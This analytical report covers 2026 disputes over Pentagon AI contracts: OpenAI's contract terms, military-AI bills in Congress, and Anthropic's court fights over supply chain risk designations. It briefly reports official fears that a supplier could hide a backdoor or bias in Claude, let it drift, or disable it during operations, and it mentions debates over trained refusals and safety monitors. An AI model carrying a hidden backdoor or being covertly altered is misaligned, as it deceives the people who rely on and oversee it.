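OpenAI has some legal support for its interpretation. American courts generally presume that the parties to a contract had in mind the law in force when they signed. The contract also cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, which suggests the parties meant that version rather than whichever one is current. OpenAI published its interpretation the day after signing, so the Pentagon had an early chance to object.

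Most of the published wording suggests that the contract does not freeze the laws and policies it cites, which helps explain why several lawyers doubt the claim that it does. The contract gives no date for Executive Order 12333 or for the "Department policy" on human control of weapons. The word "applicable" also naturally refers to the rules that apply when someone uses the model. Drafters who want to freeze a law usually refer to the law as in effect on the date of the agreement, and the published clauses contain no such phrase.

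OpenAI's interpretation also has to treat similar words differently. The Pentagon may use the models only for purposes "consistent with applicable law", and this must include new laws, or the contract would seem to permit uses that Congress had since banned. So under OpenAI's interpretation, later rules would apply if they were stricter but not if they were looser. Two parties could agree to that, but they would be wise to state it explicitly.

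The claim is strongest for the dated directive and weak for most other rules. An unpublished clause could change that, and so could an amendment, since OpenAI and the Pentagon can agree to rewrite even a contract that freezes the law. In July Warren asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether OpenAI's terms were the same on 1 May as on 28 February.

### What outsiders have learned

The 400 pages of contract files that The Intercept obtained describe the companies' work for the Pentagon in some detail but reveal little about who checks it. A supplier could learn a good deal about how the military works from the Pentagon's briefings on its missions, but the Pentagon is unlikely to use those briefings to reveal a use it wants to hide.

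The contracts attribute "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" to the AI companies, but Khlaaf sees a conflict of interest in asking them to forecast the risks of their own products and wants independent assessments instead. She told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and focused on dangers that served their interests, such as an AI arms race. She is equally uneasy about companies deciding what safeguards a military should have, which she considers a job for governments. An independent inspector with access to the records would address both concerns, but the released text doesn't provide for one.

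Congress has ordered some checks inside the Pentagon. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to adopt a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses and to form a steering committee of senior officials to set policy on advanced AI. These measures could improve testing, but the Pentagon would still be overseeing its own use of AI.

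Warren first wrote to Hegseth about the contracts on 23 March. In a July letter, she gave him until 20 July to provide the full terms, including changes proposed during the negotiations, and asked for unclassified answers where possible.

She also asked whether the Pentagon uses AI to analyze bulk data on Americans, whether it buys such data, and whether the eight agreements allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". Answers to some of these questions would avoid the arguments about contract wording. The public would learn more from a yes or no to the first than from another released clause.

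If Hegseth replied, he did not make the contracts public. A single senator cannot force a department to answer. A committee can issue a subpoena, but only with the support of its majority, and Warren's party was in the minority.

The courts have so far been more effective. Anthropic's lawsuit revealed how Claude Gov's monitor worked and who could read its scores, and The Intercept's suit produced the contract files. But a lawsuit uncovers only what the case requires, and the public record shows no similar suit over the safeguards on Gemini or Grok.

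### The bills for fiscal 2027

A new ban passed by Congress would apply beyond any one company's contract. A clause allowing any lawful use does not permit what Congress forbids, so the ban would cover Gemini and Grok as well as ChatGPT, without any supplier having to negotiate for it.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) says the bill would prohibit three uses of AI by the Pentagon, including launching nuclear weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The third is lethal strikes by autonomous weapons without human authorization, according to a press release from her office.

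Two of the three resemble Anthropic's prohibitions, but the one on weapons may be looser than the press release suggests. It bars the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment", as Responsible Statecraft quotes it. That is close to the standard in the Pentagon's directive. A statute would stop the department from abandoning that standard on its own, but officials would still have wide latitude to decide what was appropriate.

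In early June, Slotkin expected her bill to become part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy. She told NOTUS that its inclusion in the starting text showed agreement between the parties (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on military AI on 10 June, but most of the wording came from another bill, by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

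The committee's text would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it is less specific about domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic bills. That gap is important because Anthropic thought the law was most out of date on surveillance. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office nevertheless claimed credit for the "first-ever guardrails on DoD AI use" in *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026). Slotkin voted against the bill because of its cost and because it did not address the war in Iran.

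The committee went into more detail on weapons. It would write the Pentagon's existing review process into law and require that operators can supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unexpected behavior and near misses. Liang notes that the committee did not oppose these weapons, since it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

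Records of the data behind the software's targeting recommendations could do more for enforcement than another definition of human judgment. After a strike on a school, an investigator could see which data had led the software to recommend the building. If the records also showed when an officer approved the target, the investigator could work out how long the review took. The records would help only if someone outside the chain of command could read them. The Pentagon's testing office, which would check that the weapons work as intended, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

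Some specialists want clearer lines of responsibility. Tsotniashvili called the Senate provision "a step forward" but warned that without ways to hold people accountable, it might preserve only "the appearance of human control" (Oyer, 2026). Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Oyer that developers are responsible for what their systems do, and that their decisions matter more as the systems become more autonomous. A developer who cannot see how the military uses a model would find that responsibility hard to meet.

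The House bill tells the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves more of the decisions to the department. The House passed it in July by 216 to 212, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). Members of both parties also proposed a separate bill that would legally require human oversight of AI weapons, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

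A Senate vote to begin debate on the defense bill failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to MeriTalk. Democrats blocked the bill to protest the Iran war and the growth in military spending. This also delayed the bill's limits on AI, most of which Democrats had written.

Just Security thought it "increasingly likely" that the final act would contain substantive rules on military AI, while Liang considered the Senate text's path uncertain. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's version. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put robust limits into the final act.

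## Whether a company can refuse and remain a supplier

The Pentagon can normally change suppliers if it dislikes a company's terms, and Anthropic never disputed that. But besides ending purchases of Claude, the government tried to keep Anthropic out of every other federal agency and to stop military contractors from dealing with the company at all. A court in San Francisco rejected most of these measures, but a court in Washington upheld one that still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

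### Four measures against Anthropic

| Measure | What it barred | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's order, 27 February | All federal use of Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out | Judge Lin found it retaliatory and ruled that agencies may not carry it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings, 27 February | Any business with Anthropic by companies that work for the military | Lin struck it down, and the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
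| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, 3 March | Supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Lin set it aside on 27 August |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, 3 March | Claude in the Pentagon's information systems, whether the department or a contractor installs it | In force |

Hegseth based the two supply chain risk designations on different statutes. Congress passed section 3252 in 2010 to protect military systems used for work such as intelligence and command. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines supply chain risk more broadly. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the 2018 act, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic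 in court. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in Washington and one in San Francisco challenging the other three measures.

Civilian agencies began carrying out Trump's order within hours. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

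### Emil Michael's memorandum

The government's reasons come mainly from a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated 2 March. In the part about technology, Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that nobody can fully inspect how they work. He said Anthropic could hide a bias or a backdoor in Claude, or the model could "drift" as the company added data. He also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's red lines.

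Michael wrote that a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had grown into a threat to national security. He said the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He also accused the company of using the talks for publicity and of acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Finally, he complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active operations.

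Only the complaint about contract terms is undisputed. The "approval role" refers to the disputed December conversation about exceptions. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation, and the government did not dispute this in court. The passage about the press hurt the government most, because it gave Anthropic written evidence that officials had held the company's public statements against it.

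The memorandum also has procedural problems. Michael finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. A Pentagon regulation requires the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a section 3252 designation, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, made the assessment instead. He said his office had taken over such work for AI after a reorganization. Judge Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had changed the regulation.

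### San Francisco: punishment for speech

On 26 March Lin blocked the president's order, the contractor ban and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. Five months later, she ruled for Anthropic on all but one claim, though not against every agency it had sued.

The judge's main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Under the First Amendment, the government may not punish a company for speaking about public issues, even if it is free to stop buying from that company. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's measures. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures without that speech.

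Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Both announced the punishment on social media before the Pentagon had done the required paperwork. The Pentagon had also accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years, and nobody there had recorded a supply chain concern about the company before March.

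The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. But its lawyers had also written that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as an admission that Anthropic would have faced the measures even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms on 27 February. If so, its refusal to sign does not fully explain the measures.

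She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, which requires notice and a chance to respond. The company learned the factual basis for the section 3252 designation only after it sued. Michael's central fear was that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. With earlier notice, the company could have explained that it lacked the access to do so.

The designation also did not meet the statute's requirements. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Lin interpreted this as covering hidden tampering, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth also had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees did not discuss any.

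The government's reasons also kept changing. In a sworn statement on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions. Lin concluded that the official reasons were a pretext, and wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics.

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had no power to issue his order. A president who told agencies to drop a product for a better reason, and without attacking the supplier's opinions, might therefore win a similar case.

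Thayer, who filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review just by invoking national security. But he thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Under her judgment, the Pentagon can still avoid that uncertainty by buying from another supplier.

### Washington: a broader definition

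On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) left the section 4713 designation in force while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing the Pentagon's AI supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

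At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Those remarks could apply to any large language model the Pentagon uses. The government conceded this in San Francisco, and Lin counted it against the designation.

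Katsas and Rao upheld the designation on 25 September, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that the risk under the 2018 act can come from anyone able to "manipulate" how a product is built or run in a way that would "deny" one of its functions, not only from an adversary. The majority used the dictionary meanings of these words, under which to manipulate is to arrange or control something skillfully and to deny is to decline to allow it. Neither requires bad intentions, so the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

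Suppose Anthropic trains its next model to refuse to choose human targets and announces this in advance. On the majority's reading, this could count as a supply chain risk under the 2018 act, because Anthropic has designed the model to refuse a function the Pentagon may want. It would not count under section 3252 as Lin interprets it, because Anthropic is not an adversary and has not subverted anything.

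Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch". Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is the majority's best point, since Lin's findings are about installed models and the Pentagon still needs newer ones. But the Pentagon tests every new version before using it, and could reject one that refused too much. The remaining risk is a refusal that doesn't show up in testing, which could happen with any supplier's model.

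The majority also accepted Hegseth's decision to make "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude. It held that any mistake in giving Anthropic notice was harmless because an earlier hearing would have made no difference. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, considered the company's reply and refused on 3 June to change its decision.

Henderson thought the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. The word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the statute, and she concluded that it too referred to deliberate, deceptive subversion. In her view, Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She added that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national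 security threat".

Her warning matters for OpenAI, whose trained refusals and filters seem to fit the majority's definition at least as well as Claude Gov did. OpenAI says it can change the filters while the Pentagon is using the models. It avoids designation because the Pentagon accepts these safeguards, but a later secretary might not. Google would be less exposed to designation because it has reportedly promised to adjust its filters on request.

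Under the majority's reading, the secretary must still find a risk to national security before designating a company, and the company can still challenge the designation in court. But if judges defer to the secretary on the risk and don't require a bad motive, the company will have little left to argue.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The two laws define risk differently, which explains much of the courts' disagreement. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, which is worded more narrowly, so a supplier can be a risk under one law but not the other.

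The courts' findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The Washington majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for its "refusal to assent to a contract term", not for its support of AI regulation.

There is good evidence for both. Hegseth's threat on 24 February to designate Anthropic unless it accepted the clause supports the Washington majority, because it came two days before Amodei's public refusal. But the dispute had been in the news for weeks by then, and Michael's memorandum lists the company's behavior in the press as a reason for the designation. The majority's contrast also seems too narrow, because Anthropic had spoken publicly about the contract as well as about regulation in general.

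The courts were also judging different measures. Lin considered a ban covering civilian agencies and a boycott by contractors, and neither makes much sense as a response to a military contract dispute. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. Anthropic's refusal to sign could plausibly explain that exclusion, even if anger at the company explains the other measures.

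On due process, Lin saw no urgency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond, particularly since the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for months. The Washington majority thought the need to move quickly justified hearing the company afterwards. CCIA reports that the majority also called for "more deference" to the Pentagon on national security.

### The appeals

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required.

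Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians asked the court to grant Anthropic's request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's words point to a narrower kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had sided with the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but Henderson's dissent and the disagreement with Lin give the judges reasons to rehear the case.

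The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, with no decision on rehearing. If the full court declines to rehear the case, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear it.

The government appealed Lin's March injunction on 2 April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed her August judgment. Neither side has announced a settlement.

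### What Anthropic may sell, and the Mythos talks

Civilian agencies may buy Claude again, but they don't have to. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that after the March injunction, the administration removed its "supply chain risk" labels and allowed government staff and contractors to keep using Claude. Lin's August judgment lets agencies end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

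Section 4713 still bars Claude from the Pentagon's own systems. Michael wrote on X in early September, soon after Lin's judgment, that the department still considered Anthropic a supply chain risk (Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). Anthropic cannot use a partner such as Palantir to get around the designation, which also covers what contractors install.

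A military contractor may still use Claude for unrelated work, since Hegseth's wider boycott has no legal force. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, could use Claude to answer airline customers' questions but not in the software it delivers to the Air Force. Some contractors may decide the separation is not worth the trouble. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Anthropic can therefore lose business that the designation does not legally forbid.

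The government has meanwhile shown great interest in Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in important software. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. It later gave government partners access and committed resources to national security customers at no charge.

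Amodei discussed "opportunities for collaboration" with senior White House officials on 17 April, in talks that Anthropic called productive. According to news reports that Lin cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies' use of Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy it.

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the department was reportedly adopting an Anthropic model in one branch while defending its exclusion of the company in court. It is unclear how the NSA's use fits with the section 4713 designation, though an exception or the phase-out period might explain it. The government could also argue that using a model to search for software flaws is safer than relying on one in battle. But the government gave Lin no such explanation, and she treated the talks as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

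### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The contract at the center of the dispute was worth up to $200 million, a small sum for a leading AI company. The Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic in March, but the government later told Lin that it had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts.

The larger losses would come from other customers. Anthropic estimated in court that if all the measures took full effect, its revenue from defense contractors and related clients would fall by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government did not rebut these figures, but they are forecasts by a company that was asking for an injunction. They also assume a contractor boycott and a government-wide ban that courts have since blocked, so the actual loss is probably much smaller.

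Anthropic had already suffered some harm. A partner whose contract was worth millions of dollars a year to Anthropic replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defense. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them, and investors raised similar concerns.

There is less evidence of what Anthropic gained. The government cited news reports from April and June of the company's growing revenue, and a rise in its valuation, as signs that the designation had done no harm. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had protected Anthropic by then. Her judgment gives no figures for the growth, and a fast-growing AI company might have grown as much without the dispute. Public sympathy may have won it some customers, but nobody has shown how many.

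### Why eight other companies signed

Trade associations for government contractors told Lin of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Some of their members had used Claude to build products they sold to the Pentagon and now had to redesign them. The associations feared that their members could face similar treatment without any findings or process. In a separate brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers.

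The Pentagon announced its classified-network agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle on 1 May, after the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation but before its hearing. What the companies gave up varied. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's xAI train models that the military uses directly, so they faced much the same choice as Anthropic. Nvidia mainly makes chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle sell a great deal of computing power and software besides AI models. Companies that rent out servers seldom restrict what customers run on them, so for such companies accepting any lawful use may have been an ordinary business decision.

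Fear of exclusion is a more plausible motive for some signatories than for others. xAI had agreed by 23 February, the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, though the Pentagon had already told reporters that Anthropic might "pay a price". OpenAI began talks the day after the ultimatum and signed on the night of Hegseth's announcement. But Altman publicly criticized the threats and told the government that he opposed the designation, which a supplier very afraid of exclusion would have been unlikely to do.

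Google had more reason to be afraid. It signed on 27 April, less than three weeks after the D.C. Circuit left the designation in force, and it had the other government contracts and antitrust cases that Alex Turner had cited. But Google has not said it signed out of fear, and it was already supplying Gemini to the Pentagon.

Commercial interest probably influenced all eight companies. Hegseth's January memorandum made lawful-use language a standard condition of the Pentagon's AI contracts, so any company that wanted the work had to accept it. The contracts announced in 2025 were small for companies of this size, but classified work can lead to larger orders and to business with military contractors. Competitors could also get an idea of what exclusion might cost from Anthropic's forecast of billions in lost revenue, so fear and commercial interest are hard to separate.

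xAI most likely signed because it agreed with the Pentagon, since it reportedly asked for no limits of its own. Google and OpenAI have both defended military work on principle, but they also asked for language on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so they probably did not think the law was enough. They accepted the Pentagon's terms by signing, but did not necessarily prefer them.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a supplier can still refuse some demands. OpenAI says it rejected a demand for "minimal refusal rates", kept its safeguards and, three days after the government moved against Anthropic, won new wording on purchased data. Unlike Anthropic, it accepted the any-lawful-use clause before bargaining over the details.

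Later suppliers may find bargaining harder. In February, Claude was the only one of these models on the classified networks, and the Pentagon still chose to give it up. A company that refuses now can expect the Pentagon to turn to a competitor. But because the Pentagon no longer depends on any one model, it also has a weaker case for designating that company a security risk.
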